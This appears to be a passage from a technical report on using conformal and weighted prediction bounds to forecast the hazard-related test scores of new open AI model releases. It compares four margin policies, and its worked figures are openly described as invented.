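In these tests the weight fell by 1% with each step into the past, so the weights summed to nearly 100. There are too few model families to reach that sum. Suppose an analyst has 40 families in order of release and reduces the weight by 4% per step. The weights then sum to 19.3, just above the 19 needed for a finite 95% bound. If training methods changed suddenly five families ago and the earlier families no longer resemble the new release at all, those earlier families still hold 73% of the weight, and the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 22%. Faster decay would give the recent families a larger share of the weight, but the sum would drop below 19 and the 95% bound would no longer be finite.

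### When no past family resembles the release

If every past family differs completely from the release, all the total variation distances can be close to 1. With 19 families at full weight, coverage could then fall by up to 95 points, which leaves a guaranteed coverage of zero. If the analyst instead gives every family zero weight, all the weight falls on the infinite deviation and the bound is a score of 100%. Barber and colleagues state that no method can guarantee coverage in this case without further assumptions.

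An older form of weighting, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, has the same limit. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each case has a weight r, which is how common its features are among new cases divided by how common they are among old ones. The method assigns the new case's own weight to an infinite deviation. Coverage holds if the analyst knows these ratios and the relation between features and outcome has not changed.

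Both conditions are doubtful for a new family. Lin and colleagues estimate the ratios by training a classifier to distinguish old prompts from a batch of new ones, but a developer has only one new release. A new architecture may also change the relation between compute and score, which is what the analyst is worried about.

Even with correct ratios, an unusual release makes the bound infinite and therefore uninformative. If 20 past families each have a weight of 0.01 and the release has a weight of 5, the infinite deviation receives 96% of the total weight. Lin and colleagues avoid this for prompts by replacing the new case's weight with a smaller number, by default the largest weight among the old cases. Here that is 0.01, which reduces the infinite deviation's share to 4.8%. The bound is then finite, but because all the weights are now equal, it is the same as the ordinary bound for a release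 that resembles the fitted families. Lin and colleagues warn that too small a replacement can leave coverage too low when the shift is severe.

### Four policies compared

The weighting methods come from Barber and colleagues and from Lin and colleagues, and the term B²d² follows from random slopes like those Hardy and colleagues fitted. None of them proposes a rule for bounding an open release, so the four policies below are inferences from their results. The figures depend on the invented values, with B = 0.2 and a prediction of 50%.

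| Policy | Bound at d = 0 | Bound at d = 2 | Releases above the bound at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 0.79 logits | 69% | 69% | 10% |
| Margin that grows with distance | 69% | 74% | About 5% |
| Worst past offset, here 0.83 logits | 70% | 70% | 9% |
| No number before testing | None | None | – |

A fixed margin works best for a release close to the fitted families. The developer can publish it in advance, outsiders can check it, and nobody can lower it by arguing about distance. At d = 1 it is only slightly too narrow, but at d = 2 the miss rate doubles, or reaches about 32% if B is 0.8.

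A margin that grows with distance is the better choice when the fitted families vary in compute, date or sparsity, because the analyst can use their errors to estimate how fast it should grow. An analyst who doubts that the deviations are normally distributed can divide each past deviation by the standard deviation expected at its distance, rank the results, and multiply the one at the chosen rank by the standard deviation expected for the release. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, used a similar scaling for automated marking of text summaries, and their intervals widened as they corrupted more of the input. They report coverage only for the uncorrupted cases, so their results don't show whether the wider intervals were wide enough.

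A growing margin has the drawback of depending on B, which is hard to estimate precisely from existing families. The formula also gives a precise figure for a model with an unprecedented architecture, because it has no term for what makes that model different.

Using the worst past offset makes most sense when a few recipes have had exceptional results and a normal distribution would understate the chance of another. It is also easy to explain, since the developer can name the family behind the margin. But the bound then depends on one family. If the fit includes a distilled model like Phi-1.5, which scored 3.7 logits above the prediction from its compute at a slope of 2, every release with a prediction of 50% gets a bound of 98%. If the analyst leaves that model out as a special case, the bound no longer covers the next model built with the same method. The margin also stays the same at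 every distance from the fitted families unless the analyst scales it.

One of the four policies is to state no number until someone has fine-tuned and tested a sibling or the release. Only this policy can deal with a difference in kind. The fine-tuning and testing take time, computing power and expert work, and the developer may need hazardous training material to do them properly. The policy also leaves the developer without a bound while planning the training run.

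A sibling helps less when B is larger. For a release at d = 1, a sibling at the centre of the data that scores exactly on the trend lowers the bound from 70% to 64% if B is 0.2, but only from 83% to 81% if B is 0.8. When slopes vary that much, the developer has to test the release itself. On a 200-question test, a score of 50% has a sampling margin of about 6 points, which gives a bound of 56%. The developer then has to add an allowance for outsiders who fine-tune the model more skilfully.

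A developer can combine the last policy with the growing margin by using the margin to cover differences that vary among the fitted families and withholding a number if the release has an important feature that none of them shares. For the invented release, if hazard-related test results already exist for mixtures from several families, the analyst can estimate w and its spread and state a bound of 84%, plus any adjustment for date. If results exist only for dense models, the analyst should not state a bound until the developer has fine-tuned and tested the mixture.
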